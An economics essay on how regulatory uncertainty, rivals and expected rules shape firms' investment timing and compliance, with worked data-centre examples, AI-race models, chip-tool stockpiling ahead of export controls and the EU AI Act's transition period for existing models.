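When a company seeks approval for a new kind of medical device in the United States, the company and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) may both be unsure what evidence the approval should require. Stern (2017), in *Innovation under regulatory uncertainty*, found that the first company to enter a new device category spends 7.2 months (34%) longer in the approval process than the companies that follow it. By a rough calculation, the delay adds at least 7% to the cost of bringing a high-risk device to market.

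The delay in approving medical devices had little to do with how novel the technology was. When the FDA published guidance on nine types of device, approval times for later entrants fell by about 40%, or 6.1 months, according to Smith School of Business' *Counting the Costs, and Opportunities, of Medical Tech Regulation*. Some of that gain may have come from FDA reviewers' growing experience with the devices, since guidance tends to come after the first few applications. *Innovation Under Regulatory Uncertainty* (Stern, 2014) measured delay in the approval process, not how long companies waited before applying. But the delay seems to affect who goes first. Stern found that the share of companies short of money was 25% to 52% lower among first entrants than among followers.

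Stern could compare approval times before and after the FDA explained its requirements. Researchers studying the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's privacy law, can't separate the effect of uncertainty as easily. When the law took effect in 2018, companies had to start paying to comply while they were still unsure how regulators would interpret it. Vinals Musquera and Babwah Brennen cite research covering 61 countries, which found that profits fell by 8% and sales by 2% at companies heavily exposed to European markets. The losses were larger for small technology companies, while big IT service providers saw no significant decline.

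An 8% fall in profits could come entirely from lawyers, software and lost data, even if uncertainty had no effect. Other researchers found that after the GDPR, venture funding fell and companies shifted from radical new products towards small improvements. Vinals Musquera and Babwah Brennen suggest that uncertainty about how to comply may explain part of this shift, but companies would also make that shift if they knew exactly what the law required and found it expensive. Some companies gained from the law because it increased demand for privacy technology.

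Uncertainty and compliance costs should affect investment differently over time. As courts and regulators interpret a law, companies that were waiting should start to invest again, while investment that compliance costs made unprofitable should not come back. Researchers could also look at what companies do when a regulator explains a provision without changing it. They can't tell which cause is responsible from a fall in investment in the first year or two after a law takes effect.

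### German power companies that went ahead

Some companies invest before regulations are settled. *Regulatory Uncertainty* (Hoffmann, Trautmann and Hamprecht, 2009) studied companies that produced 80% of Germany's electricity, at a time when the rules of the European carbon market were still unsettled. Power plants are expensive and last for decades, so the theory would seem to give these companies a strong reason to wait. The study found three reasons why they did not necessarily postpone their investments.

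Some companies invested to secure resources that would help them against competitors. *Uncertain climate regulations* (2009), a summary from the journal's publisher, describes them as expecting to benefit from moving before their rivals. Others invested because the new project would complement something they already had or were building. Investing was also a way to relieve pressure from society to reduce emissions.

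The first two reasons fit the theory in the previous section because both make waiting more costly. Social pressure also fits if a company expects to lose by ignoring it. So the study is consistent with the theory, and it shows that the cost of delay can outweigh the value of the information gained by waiting.

Because Hoffmann's research was a case study, we can't tell from it how much the companies would have invested under clear rules. They may have gone ahead with some plants and held back others. Gulen and Ion's average could be right for the economy as a whole even if most of the companies Hoffmann studied never delayed anything.

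### Does uncertainty consistently discourage investment?

The evidence supports a narrower claim than the one in the Brookings commentary. The four studies that best separate uncertainty from bad news, by Kellogg, Dolls and colleagues, Fuchs and colleagues, and Wang and colleagues, all found that uncertainty reduces investment. But they concern uncertain prices and subsidies. None tests what a company does when it can't tell whether a rule will cover it or how officials will enforce it. Where researchers have studied regulation more directly, as with the GDPR and the US renewable-energy laws, the effect of uncertainty is mixed with the effect of the rule's cost or the fear of a worse rule.

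Some of the evidence that Vinals Musquera and Babwah Brennen cite is even less relevant, such as a finding that uncertainty about monetary policy reduces corporate innovation. *The Macroeconomic Effects of Climate Policy Uncertainty* (2026), by Gavriilidis, Känzig and colleagues, is more relevant. They looked for changes in US climate-policy uncertainty that the state of the economy had not caused, and found that investment and research spending fell more at companies with greater exposure to climate change.

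"Discourages" can also mean either delay or permanent loss. The rebound Gulen and Ion found suggests delay, whereas the fall in German green investment had lasted seven quarters when Steffen's data ended. The managers in the experiment rated their willingness to invest but did not say whether they would return to the project later. Companies also sometimes hurry to build before an expected rule arrives.

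### What carries over to AI developers

The direction of the effect probably carries over to frontier AI, at least for spending that developers can't undo. Gulen and Ion's finding on irreversibility implies that a long compute contract should be more sensitive to policy than a training run. Ceccarelli and colleagues' results suggest that a developer unsure of future rules will prefer commitments it can get out of. The work on reversals is relevant to the United States, where one administration's AI policy may not survive the next. If governments start requiring approval for models, Stern's results suggest that the first developer to submit a new kind of model could face the longest review.

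The size of these effects doesn't carry over to frontier AI. Gulen and Ion averaged over thousands of companies, most of them in slow-growing businesses, while only a few companies train frontier models. An 8.7% cut in investment would be almost impossible to detect at a company growing as fast as Anthropic. With so few developers, one company's decision also changes the prospects of the others. Kellogg could ignore these interactions because no Texas oil company was large enough to affect the price of oil, but warned that the same approach would be questionable in most other industries.

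Waiting was also safer for the oil companies because nobody else could drill in their fields. A frontier developer that waits may lose customers, chips or researchers to a rival, and may not get them back if most of the profits go to whoever is ahead. The German power companies are a better comparison in this respect because a few large companies dominated their industry and some invested early to get ahead of competitors.

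Waiting also costs AI developers more than it costs oil companies, because a finished model that a developer holds back loses value with each new release from its competitors, while oil left in the ground will still be there next year. Once drilled, though, an oil well loses its value about as quickly as an AI model, since the output of a typical well in Kellogg's data halved within seven months.

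## When do rivals make firms invest early in spite of unclear rules?

The case for waiting depends on the opportunity still being there after the vote. If a competitor could take part of it in the meantime, a firm may do better to invest before it knows the rules.

### A rival in the data-centre example

In the data-centre example, the developer gains $1 billion on average by building now and $2.73 billion by waiting a year for the vote. Suppose a rival would use that year to take a share s of the centre's value after a good vote, by signing up customers first. Waiting then gains, in billions of dollars,

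½ × [16 × (1 − s) − 10] / 1.1

This falls to $1 billion when s is about 24%, the same threshold as for value lost through delay alone. If the rival would take more than that, the developer should build now, even though the strict rule may pass.

A 24% loss is enough because the developer would still pay the full $10 billion for a centre with fewer customers. Its profit after a good vote would fall by 63%, from $6 billion to $2.2 billion. If the rival would take either the whole opportunity or none of it, building now is better when the chance of losing it exceeds 63%. *Strategic investment under uncertainty*, a survey of this research, describes both a steady cost of waiting and a risk of sudden loss, and notes that both imply earlier investment. Neither version explains why the rival moves.

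Suppose both developers face the same choice. If one builds while the other waits, the builder takes 30% of the other's value after a good vote, or $4.8 billion. The table shows one developer's average gain in billions of dollars.

| | Rival builds now | Rival waits |
|---|---|---|
| Developer builds now | 1.00 | 3.40 |
| Developer waits | 0.55 | 2.73 |

Each developer does better by building now, whatever its rival does, so both build and gain $1 billion each. This is a prisoner's dilemma, because each would have gained $2.73 billion if both had waited. If the early builder could take less than about 22%, both would wait. Between 22% and 24%, one would build and the other would wait.

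### How early the first company moves

Fudenberg and Tirole (1985) showed in *Preemption and Rent Equalization in the Adoption of New Technology* that when two firms compete, the threat of a rival acting first removes the advantage of being first. If leading were worth more than following at some date, each firm would try to invest before the other, moving investment earlier until the two positions were worth the same. The result does not carry over to markets with more than two firms.

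Nguyen Huu's formulas for a two-firm market with fluctuating demand show how large the effect can be. In the earlier case of 4% rates and 20% volatility, a company with no rival waits until a project is worth twice its cost. If there are two companies, and each would earn twice as much alone in the market as it would sharing it, one invests when its project is worth only 1.11 times the cost, after allowing for the other's later arrival. The other waits until its own project is worth twice the cost. If being alone brings only 1.5 times as much profit, the first company invests at 1.25 times the cost.

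In models with many competitors, companies invest when a project is worth barely more than it costs, and the option to wait is worth almost nothing.

### When rivals wait together

Competition doesn't always speed up investment. Fudenberg and Tirole also found that if a firm gains little by moving first, both firms can adopt a technology late.

In the data-centre example, suppose the early builder captures only half of what the waiting developer loses, and smaller suppliers take the rest. If the rival waits, a developer now gains $2.20 billion by building and $2.73 billion by waiting. If the rival builds, waiting still gains only $0.55 billion, less than the developer would gain by building too. Each developer should therefore do what it expects the other to do, so both could build early or both could wait.

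Weeds (1999), in *Strategic Delay in a Real Options Model of R&D Competition*, found that two firms may even wait longer than one firm would alone. In her model, two firms can each start an irreversible research project, and the first to make the discovery gets a patent whose value fluctuates. Once one firm starts, the other may follow immediately, which begins a costly race. Firms that foresee this hold back. Greater uncertainty about the patent's value can make joint delay easier to sustain, because both firms gain more by waiting. Under other conditions, one firm invests early, as in Fudenberg and Tirole's model.

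Rivals can delay together only if each can respond quickly when another moves. A developer that signs for scarce chips leaves fewer for its competitors, who may need months to find others, so waiting to sign is risky. A competitor with a finished model can respond much faster to another company's release. This suggests that unclear rules are more likely to make developers jointly delay releases than jointly delay compute contracts.

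### Long construction times

Bar-Ilan and Strange showed in 1996 that, even without a rival, uncertainty can bring investment forward if a project takes a long time to build. A company that waits for good news before starting misses the income from the good years while it builds. If it can abandon a half-built project, starting early exposes it to only part of the loss from bad news.

The developer in the earlier example can buy a $2 billion site now and spend the other $8 billion after the vote. We assume that if it waits to buy the site, the centre opens a year later and loses 14% of its value. In both rows below, a centre that opens on time is worth $11 billion on average.

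| Worth without the rule / with it ($bn) | Gain from starting now and stopping after a bad vote ($bn) | Gain from waiting ($bn) |
|---|---|---|
| 16 / 6 | 1.64 | 1.71 |
| 20 / 2 | 3.45 | 3.27 |

When the gap between the outcomes widens, starting now becomes better than waiting. Because the developer can stop, it can't lose more than the $2 billion however harsh the rule is, while a better good outcome increases what it would lose by waiting a year. Without the option to stop, a wider gap would only strengthen the case for waiting, as before.

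Maoz (2008), in *Time-to-Build and the Inverse U-Shape Investment-Uncertainty Relationship*, solved a modified version of Bar-Ilan and Strange's model. If construction is quick, uncertainty reduces investment. If it is slow enough, investment rises with uncertainty up to a point and then falls, and the range over which it rises is wider for slower projects. *Time-to-Build and Capacity Choice* contains a special case in which uncertainty doesn't change when a company should build or on what scale. This holds if construction takes longer than a certain time and the company doesn't discount the future.

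Anthropic's staged data-centre scheme fits this account better than its long cloud contracts.

### Models of an AI race

The models so far treat rivals as competitors for profit. Economists who study AI races also consider the risk that one developer's haste causes a disaster that harms every developer. None of the four models below includes uncertain regulation.

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the precipice*, modelled several teams trying to build the first very powerful AI. Each team chooses once how much safety to give up for speed, so none can wait to see what its rivals or a government will do. More teams, and more hostility between them, can make a disaster more likely, especially if risk-taking matters more than skill. The danger also rises as teams learn more about one another.

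*Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that react to each other. Both advance at the same speed until they choose to stop, and they can't restart. Advancing carries a known and rising risk of a disaster that ends both firms' profits, but using existing technology is safe. If each firm immediately sees when the other stops, the race ends no earlier than a firm without competition would stop, and no later than a firm would stop if it kept wrongly assuming that its rival was about to quit.

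In one of their examples, rivalry makes firms develop for longer before stopping. If the firms share the market equally whatever they build, they stop after 1.0 unit of development time. If customers favour the more capable product and the example's other values are unchanged, the firms stop somewhere between 1.9 and 3.5 units. If they stop at 3.5 units, the rate of disaster is 0.8 per unit of time, compared with 0.3 when they share the market equally.

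The race gets worse when firms are slow to notice that a rival has stopped, because the firm that stopped falls behind in the meantime. If the delay is long enough, there is an equilibrium in which neither firm ever stops and disaster is certain. When firms also have little trust that their rival is rational, this is the only outcome.

In Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, firms can slow down, pause and start again. Safety knowledge improves at a fixed speed, and danger arises whenever the more advanced firm's capability is ahead of it. What happens depends on the "effective hazard", the constant rate of disaster that would make racing worth exactly what it is worth under the actual risk. The model has two cutoffs:

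- Below (1 − g) × (α − β), the firms can't agree to keep pace with safety for ever.
- Above (1 − g) × α, they can keep pace with safety, and racing whatever happens is no longer an equilibrium.

Let g be the speed of safety progress as a fraction of the firms' top speed, α the rate at which a firm's own progress raises its profit, and β the rate at which its rival's progress lowers it. With g at one half, α at 2 and β at 1, the cutoffs are 0.5 and 1. Between them, either racing or restraint can persist, depending on what each firm expects the other to do. Faster safety progress lowers both cutoffs because a firm that moves only as fast as safety progress gives up less growth.

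The model also includes a lag between developing a capability internally and releasing it. During the lag, a firm can race without its rival knowing. If safety advances at half the top speed of development, a firm that races during a six-month lag gains a lead worth three months of full-speed development before its rival can respond. For a middle range of risk, restraint therefore lasts only if the lag is short enough. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that outside evaluators with access to internal work, such as the research group METR, could shorten the lag.

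Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, models three labs that each choose a fixed share of their computing power for research that makes AI more capable. Arriving earlier improves a lab's chance of a commercial prize, but a catastrophe at any lab destroys the value of all three. In the model, going from AI that can automate machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses top human experts takes 18 months if the labs race and 69 months under a common rule on research. The chance of catastrophe is 75% in the race and 6% under the rule.

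A lab in this model slows down only if a month's delay reduces the accumulated risk by at least

N × r + κ × (N − 1) × π

where N is the number of labs, r the monthly discount rate, κ the advantage of arriving a month earlier, and π the prize's share of the industry's total value. With three labs, r at 0.25%, κ at 7.5% and π at one half, this comes to about 8.3%. A common rule would accept a month's delay for a reduction of only 0.25%, because somebody wins the prize at any speed.

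Gan took the 18 months and the 75% as inputs from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and chose κ so that racing labs would devote half of their compute to research. The model is therefore better evidence of how far a common rule could slow such a race than of how fast developers are racing now. When Gan assumed a 25% risk at full speed, the common rule reduced it to 3.8%.

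### A race between people

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, paired participants recruited online as rival companies in a race. In each round, a participant chose safe development, which moved the company one step, or unsafe development, which moved it 1.5 steps and gave a larger immediate payoff. The race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20% chance of ending after each round. The company that had gone further won 100 units of experimental money, or the two split the prize if they tied.

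Unsafe choices increased the chance that a winner would suffer a setback and lose everything earned in the race. The maximum chance was 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. In an average race of nine rounds, two participants who always chose safe development would earn 59 units each. If both always chose unsafe development, they would each earn about 61 units on average when the maximum was 10%, but 27 when it was 60%.

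In their planned comparison of the 60% and 90% groups, Fernández Domingos and Han found no difference in how often people chose unsafe development. Participants' general attitudes to risk didn't predict their choices. The researchers then looked for other patterns in 2,888 decisions by 338 people. The odds that a participant made an unsafe choice were roughly twice as high when a rival had just made one.

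The evidence on falling behind is weaker than the paper's title suggests. When both participants had just chosen safely, each step further behind was associated with about one-third higher odds of an unsafe choice. This result was barely statistically significant in one version of the analysis and not significant in another. After a participant's own unsafe choice, the estimated association was in the opposite direction. These analyses were unplanned and could show only associations, so the safest conclusion is that participants tended to match their rival's risk-taking. The experiment had no regulator and no option to wait.

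### Rules for everyone and rules for some

The race models leave out rules that might arrive later, such as a law that could reduce the value of what companies have already built. Nguyen Huu's random regulator adds uncertainty only about who gets permission. The effect of a later law like this depends on whom it would bind.

Suppose first that the strict rule would bind both data-centre developers. It would reduce what each can win, so the threat from a rival must be larger to justify building before the vote. If the rule has a 30% chance of passing, the minimum loss from waiting that justifies building early is 8% of the centre's value. This minimum rises to 24% at a 50% chance and about 38% at 60%. Above 60%, building before the vote loses money on average even if the developer would lose everything by waiting.

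Now suppose the rule would bind only one developer, and half of the value it lost would go to the other. The exempt developer's centre would be worth $16 billion without the rule and $21 billion with it. Because the rule can't hurt it, the exempt developer has no reason to wait. It gains $8.5 billion by building now and $7.7 billion by waiting, even if its rival would take none of its value. The developer that the rule would bind still does better by waiting if it would lose 10% of its value to the early builder, gaining $2 billion instead of $1 billion. If it would lose 30%, it does better by building now too. At a 10% loss, both developers would wait if the rule would bind both, so exempting one leads it to build earlier.

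Gan's model gives a similar but more complicated result for research speed. The hurdle depends on the prize's share of the industry's value, so a rule that took the same fraction of all the labs' value would not slow them. If the rule reduced only the winner's prize, by two thirds, the labs would devote 8% of their compute to research instead of 50%, and the risk of catastrophe would fall from 75% to 49%. Uncertainty about such a rule would affect the labs only by changing the average prize, because each lab chooses its speed once and can't revise it. In a model that let labs change speed after a vote, they would have a reason to wait.

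In Gan's model, restricting one lab to the pace of the common rule makes the other two slow down a little, from 50% to 35%. Each now has a better chance of winning and therefore more to lose in a catastrophe. By Gan's formula, they would race harder than before only if the restriction also increased the prize by more than about a third, for instance by removing a strong competitor from the market. The risk of catastrophe falls only to 57%, compared with 6% if the same limit applied to all three.

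An expected rule is therefore most likely to speed up a race when it would bind some developers and leave the rest with a much larger market. This could happen even if lawmakers don't intend it. SB 53 already exempts smaller developers from its heavier duties, and Chinese developers could still gain from a US law that bound every American developer.

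## When does an expected rule make firms rush to act before it?

An expected rule, like a rival, can put a company that waits at a disadvantage. Lawmakers often grandfather what already exists or give its owners extra time to comply, and some actions are so hard to undo that a later rule can't reach them. In each case a company that acts early escapes part of the rule, so it has more reason to hurry as the rule becomes more likely.

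### Building before the vote

In the data-centre example, an even chance of a strict rule makes it better to wait a year for the vote. Now suppose the legislature might exempt existing buildings, so a centre built today has a chance g of escaping the rule. If the strict rule passes, an exemption raises the centre's value from $6 billion to $16 billion. The rule passes half the time, so the possible exemption raises the average gain from building now from $1 billion to 1 + 5g billion dollars. Waiting still gains $2.73 billion, because a developer that builds after the vote gets no exemption. Building now is therefore better once g passes about 35%.

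An exempt centre may also face less competition, since nobody else can build one like it after the vote. If the lower competition raised its value under the strict rule to $21 billion, building now would gain 1 + 7.5g, and the developer should hurry once g passes 23%.

Extra time can be nearly as good as a full exemption if the asset doesn't last long. Suppose the strict rule takes a constant share of the centre's earnings, but existing centres have a few years before the rule applies to them. The developer needs about four and a half years of extra time to prefer building now if earnings stay level, but only one year if earnings fall by 30% a year as the chips age.

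Uncertainty about open weights could delay a release or hasten it, depending on whether the law would punish past publication. The risk of liability for published weights is a reason to delay publishing them. But if the law would only forbid new publication, a developer that wants its model in public use should publish before the ban, even without an exemption for earlier releases, because no government can collect the copies afterwards.

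### Taxes that will rise and subsidies that may end

*Public policies against global warming* (Sinn, 2008) argued that gradually tightening climate policy could speed up global warming, because owners of fossil fuels who expect lower prices later will extract more now. *The Green Paradox* (Sinn, 2015) applies its title to any policy that backfires this way by threatening future demand.

Suppose an oil company can sell a barrel today for a profit of $60 or in ten years for a profit of $100. At 5% interest, $100 in ten years is worth $61 today, so the company waits. If it expects a carbon tax of $10 a barrel by then, its future profit falls to $90, worth $55 today, so it sells now. If the $10 tax instead started today and never changed, selling now would bring a profit of only $50, less than the $55 from waiting, so the company would wait.

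The company hurries because it expects the tax to rise, and uncertainty about the tax gives it no extra reason to. An even chance of a $20 tax or no tax also gives an average future profit of $90. If the company kept the barrel, it would sell it in ten years under either outcome, so it gains nothing by waiting to learn the tax. The paradox also requires spare capacity, since a company whose wells already run at full speed can't move later production forward.

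Subsidies can have a similar effect when a government may withdraw them. Hassett and Metcalf (1999), in *Investment with Uncertain Tax Policy*, compared two ways an investment tax credit might change. If the credit changes continuously, like a price, more uncertainty delays investment. If it stays fixed for years and then jumps, which is closer to how tax law works, more uncertainty can bring investment forward, because a company that has the credit today may suddenly lose it.

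In the data-centre example, a 20% credit would cut the cost to $8 billion, so building now would gain $3 billion. Waiting for the vote would gain $3.64 billion if the developer was sure to keep the credit and $2.73 billion if it was sure to lose it. The developer would therefore gain more by building at once if it thinks the credit has more than a 70% chance of disappearing within the year. A company without a credit has the opposite incentive, to wait in case the government introduces one.

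### Cutting trees before the woodpeckers arrive

The US Endangered Species Act makes it illegal to damage the habitat of an endangered species. The red-cockaded woodpecker, one of these species, nests in old pine trees. A landowner in North Carolina with old pines and no woodpeckers could cut the trees freely, but would lose that right if birds moved in from a nearby colony. Preserving habitat for a single colony could cost an owner $30,000 to $200,000 in timber.

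Lueck and Michael (2003), in *Preemptive Habitat Destruction Under the Endangered Species Act*, modelled the owner's decision. The owner should cut early if

chance that the restrictions will apply × loss if they do > cost of cutting early.

An owner who would lose $100,000 under restrictions and sees a 10% chance of them should cut now if cutting early costs less than $10,000. Bernanke's bad news principle has the same form, except that here the bad news hurts the owner who waited.

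Lueck and Michael tested this on 1,199 private forest plots that the US Forest Service surveyed in 1984–85 and again in 1989–90. For 50-year-old trees, the chance that the owner would harvest in that period was 44.1% with no woodpecker colonies within 15 miles and 50.9% with 171. Owners near many colonies also cut their trees 2.5 to 3.3 years younger. Lueck and Michael suspect that a few owners cut much earlier and most changed nothing.

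Though the extra cutting was a small share of the forest, it mattered a lot for the birds. Lueck and Michael estimate that in the Sandhills region it removed enough habitat for 21 to 67 colonies, when private land there had held only 84 in the early 1980s. The evidence is weaker for colonies within five miles, whose number had no statistically significant effect, perhaps because the restrictions already kept some owners that close to the birds from cutting.

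Zhang (2004) also found in *Endangered Species and Timber Harvesting* that owners near the woodpeckers were more likely to cut their timber, and to clear the whole stand when they did. Years later, one town issued 368 timber-cutting permits within months, largely because owners feared the federal restrictions, according to *More on ESA-Induced Habitat Loss*, a post on the law blog The Volokh Conspiracy.

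However, the rush doesn't always happen. Lueck and Michael (2004) found early cutting in the 1980s but little in the 1990s. In 1992 officials drafted guidance that halved the land an owner had to protect for each colony, and in 1995 they began promising no further restrictions to owners who accepted a baseline number of birds. Both changes made it safer for owners to leave old trees standing, which probably explains part of the difference.

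Landowners can act even faster when they know a rule has been proposed. After North Carolina's regulators proposed stricter rules on draining wetlands, owners drained 15 to 20 times the usual yearly amount within a few months in 1999, according to a newspaper report that Lueck and Michael cite.

### Old boilers that never retire

The US Clean Air Act required new coal power plants to install expensive pollution controls but exempted existing ones. In a discussion published in the environmental-law journal ELR (2016), the law professor Richard Revesz explained that regulators often grant such exemptions to win the support of existing companies or at least soften their opposition.

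An exemption of this kind gives owners a reason to keep old equipment. Bushnell and Wolfram (2006), in *The Economic Effects of Vintage Differentiated Regulations*, warned that it could raise pollution for a time if older, dirtier plants stayed open longer or ran harder. Bialek-Gregory, Gregory and colleagues (2025), in *Still Your Grandfather's Boiler*, found that exemption lowered a boiler's chance of retiring in a given year by 2.4 percentage points, or 60%. Exempt boilers also ran for about 1,150 more hours a year, and the extra sulphur dioxide did up to $2.5 billion of damage a year.

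These studies measure how long owners kept exempt boilers, and they don't establish that anyone rushed to build one before the cut-off. But they suggest what a company could gain by rushing, since the exemption still affected owners' decisions long after the law passed.

### Chinese purchases of chip-making machines

Chinese chipmakers, which supply some of the chips that Chinese AI developers use, have faced a series of US export controls since October 2022. They depend on foreign machines, especially the Dutch company ASML's lithography scanners, which print circuits onto silicon. A sales ban doesn't affect scanners that have already reached China, so buyers have a reason to get them before it takes effect.

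Chinese customs data fit this account. AleksandarK reported in *China Ramps Up Semiconductor Imports Ahead of Export Restrictions* that China imported nearly $5 billion of chip-making tools in June and July 2023, up from $2.9 billion in the same months of 2022, as the US and its allies prepared new restrictions. The journalist Ann Cao reported imports of $4.3 billion in October 2023, when the US tightened its own controls, up from $2.4 billion a year earlier. The economist Sander Tordoir, quoted in the Centre for European Reform's *China's soaring Dutch imports signal stockpiling of ASML kit*, said Dutch exports to China had jumped because of purchases of ASML machines "before the drawbridge gets pulled up".

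Some of this increase would have happened anyway, because China was also building new chip factories. The October comparison probably also exaggerates the rush, since the first big US controls came in October 2022 and may have reduced that month's imports.

Imports of finished chips are weaker evidence. They reached $349 billion in the first eleven months of 2024, up 10.5%, and The Star's *Chip war* (2024) linked the rise to fear of tighter controls. But most of those chips have nothing to do with AI. In the first two months of 2023, soon after the US tightened its controls, the volume of chip imports fell 26.5%, which Fortune (2023) attributed partly to a slump in semiconductor sales.

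Later figures are harder to interpret. China's direct imports of US chip-making tools fell by more than 34% in 2025, to about $2 billion. But three leading US toolmakers each earned over 30% of their sales in China, according to KrASIA's *China snaps up US chip tools via Southeast Asia*, so direct imports miss much of the trade. TechInsights' *China Analysis* (2026) reported that China's total imports of chip-making equipment were growing more slowly by March 2026. Companies that had bought ahead and needed less could explain the slowdown, but Chinese toolmakers were also gaining market share.

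In 2026 the threat became more specific. The MATCH Act, a bill attached to the Senate's defence legislation, would ban sales to China of immersion scanners, the most advanced lithography machines China can still buy. In September, Rahmoune's *RAM : CXMT et YMTC ont accumulé en masse des machines DUV d'ASML* (2026) reported that two Chinese memory-chip makers held enough ASML machines for three years of expansion. A month later, Benchmark.pl's *Chińczycy rzucili się na sprzęt Holendrów. Chcą zrobić zapasy na 3 lata* (2026) described Chinese companies buying in bulk before they lost access.

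The count in *China stockpiled 343 immersion DUV tools for advanced chipmaking* (Shilov, 2026) is better evidence of how much capacity Chinese companies have bought than of how much they hold in reserve. *Lithography War*, by the pseudonymous commentator lithos_graphein (2026), estimates that about 350 advanced scanners are in operation in China, so the 343 machines aren't necessarily sitting in warehouses.

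Unlike a data centre, a stockpile becomes more valuable under a strict rule, because the company already owns what it can no longer buy. Suppose a chipmaker will need a $50 million scanner next year, when it will be worth $80 million to the company. At a 10% discount rate, buying today gains $22.7 million in present value, and waiting gains $27.3 million if sales are still legal. If the company has no other supplier, a ban would reduce the gain from waiting to zero, so it should buy early once the chance of a ban passes about 17%.

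This protection isn't complete. The Senate version of the MATCH Act would also stop ASML from servicing machines already in China, according to lithos_graphein. In the data-centre example's terms, a servicing ban lowers g, the chance that an early purchase escapes the rule. Firms would therefore have less reason to stockpile scanners but more reason to stockpile spare parts.

### Europe's extra time for existing models

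The EU AI Act's duties for general-purpose models began to apply on 2 August 2025, a date developers had known for a year. Developers have until 2 August 2027 to make models they released before then comply. Two years is most of a frontier model's commercial life, so the extension looks valuable, and one might expect many releases in July 2025.

The largest developers' release dates give little sign of a rush to beat the cut-off. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.1 on 5 August and OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August. Either company could probably have launched a week earlier if it had cared much about the extension. But they may not have needed to. Under guidelines that the European Commission published in July 2025, later versions built by the same developer from the same large training run count as the same model, so some releases after the cut-off could still qualify for the extension.

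Two launches also provide no evidence about smaller developers. To establish that firms rushed, researchers would have to count new models on the European market in the weeks before and after the cut-off and compare the counts with those elsewhere.

The extension was also worth less than it seems. Enforcement began a year after the cut-off, so a developer that missed the cut-off faced little extra risk in that first year. The extension mattered mainly in the second year, when the model was already ageing. A developer that planned to release another model soon would have to set up compliance work for that model anyway.

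The exemption may affect developers more after the cut-off than before it. If updates to an old model count as the same model, a developer can put off its duties by improving that model instead of training a new one, as utilities did by keeping their exempt boilers. Competition limits this, because AI customers switch to better models much faster than electricity customers respond to better boilers.

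### A likely rule or an unclear one?

The data-centre example can separate the two causes of a rush. The table shows the developer's average gain, in billions of dollars, as the chance of the strict rule rises.

| Chance of the strict rule | Build now, exemption certain | Build now, no exemption | Wait for the vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 6.00 | 6.00 | 5.45 |
| 25% | 6.00 | 3.50 | 4.09 |
| 50% | 6.00 | 1.00 | 2.73 |
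| 75% | 6.00 | −1.50 | 1.36 |
| 100% | 6.00 | −4.00 | 0.00 |

If exemption is certain, the developer has the most reason to hurry when the rule is sure to pass. The advantage of building now grows from $3.27 billion at a 50% chance of passage, when the vote is hardest to predict, to $6 billion at 100%.

Greater uncertainty about how harsh the rule will be can either speed up or delay building. Suppose the strict rule still has a 50% chance, but the centre's value without an exemption is now either $16 billion or $6 billion instead of $12 billion or $10 billion, so the average stays at $11 billion. If the chance of exemption is 60%, the advantage of building now grows from $0.69 billion to $1.27 billion, because the developer would probably keep the higher value even under the strict rule. If the chance of exemption is only 20%, an advantage of $0.29 billion becomes a disadvantage of $0.73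 billion. In this example, a less predictable rule speeds up building only if the chance of exemption is above about 45%.

Most of the measured rushes look like responses to a likely rule. The woodpecker restrictions were already law, but owners didn't know whether they would apply to their land. Harvesting rose with the number of colonies nearby, and so with the chance of restrictions. Lueck and Michael had no way to compare owners who faced the same expected loss but different amounts of uncertainty, so their results don't show whether uncertainty alone would make anyone harvest early.

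The clearest example of firms rushing to act before an uncertain rule comes from early 2023. Chinese companies placed unusually large orders with Japanese chip-tool suppliers, partly because they feared export controls that Tokyo had not formally begun to draft, a source told the South China Morning Post. The Japanese suppliers, meanwhile, were waiting for clearer guidance. This evidence is anecdotal, since the newspaper had little hard data on stockpiling at that point, but it fits the theory because only the buyers could protect themselves by acting early.

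Governments sometimes try to prevent a rush by giving little notice. On 16 November 2026 the US Commerce Department issued a rule that tightened its controls on advanced chips and took effect three days later, according to Yicai Global's *Chinese AI Chipmakers Turn to Domestic Suppliers Amid Tighter US Export Controls*. Almost no one can order and receive a large shipment in three days. But a buyer that expects the next rule to arrive just as suddenly has a reason to keep a large stock at all times and to start buying at the first rumour.

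## Do unclear standards push firms above or below the minimum?

A developer that has decided when to build and release a model must still decide how much to spend on making it safe. If the law set an exact minimum, the developer could spend just enough to meet it. But many laws set vague standards, such as "reasonable" care, and a company learns what the standard required only when a court judges its conduct.

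In theory, companies tend to do more than a standard requires if it is slightly vague and less if it is very vague (*Some Effects of Uncertainty on Compliance with Legal Standards*, Craswell and Calfee, 1984; *Deterrence and Uncertain Legal Standards*, Craswell and Calfee, 1986).

### A standard somewhere around 50

Suppose a firm would choose a safety level of 30 if no law applied. Each unit above 30 costs the firm 1, and it pays a penalty of 40 if a court finds it fell short of the standard. Assume for now that a court examines every firm.

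If the firm knows the standard is 50, it spends 20 to reach 50 and avoids the penalty of 40. It gains nothing by going further.

Now suppose the standard is equally likely to be anywhere from 40 to 60. Within that range, each extra unit of safety costs the firm 1 and lowers the chance of a penalty by 5 percentage points, which is worth 2. The firm therefore raises its safety level to 60, where it can't fall short. This costs 30, less than the penalty of 40 it would pay for staying at 30.

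If the standard could be anywhere from 25 to 75, an extra unit lowers the chance of a penalty by only 2 percentage points, which reduces the expected penalty by 0.8. Since the unit costs 1, the firm stays at 30 and accepts a 90% chance of paying the penalty. Its expected penalty is 36, while removing the risk entirely would cost 45.

| What the firm knows about the standard | Level it chooses | Its expected cost | Penalty needed to move it from 30 |
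|---|---|---|---|
| Exactly 50 | 50 | 20 | More than 20 |
| Between 40 and 60 | 60 | 30 | More than 30 |
| Between 25 and 75 | 30 | 36 | More than 50 |

The average standard is 50 in every row, so the differences come from vagueness alone. With a range of 31 to 69 the firm would choose 69, but with any range wider than 30 to 70 it would drop abruptly to 30.

The abrupt drop also occurs when the possible standards follow a bell curve around 50 instead of being equally likely. The firm chooses about 58 when the standard deviation is 5 and about 60 when it is 10, but goes back to 30 when it is 15.

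A government that clarifies a standard could therefore raise or lower safety. Narrowing the range from 25–75 to 40–60 would double the firm's safety level to 60, with no change in the penalty. Setting the standard at exactly 50 would then cut the level to 50.

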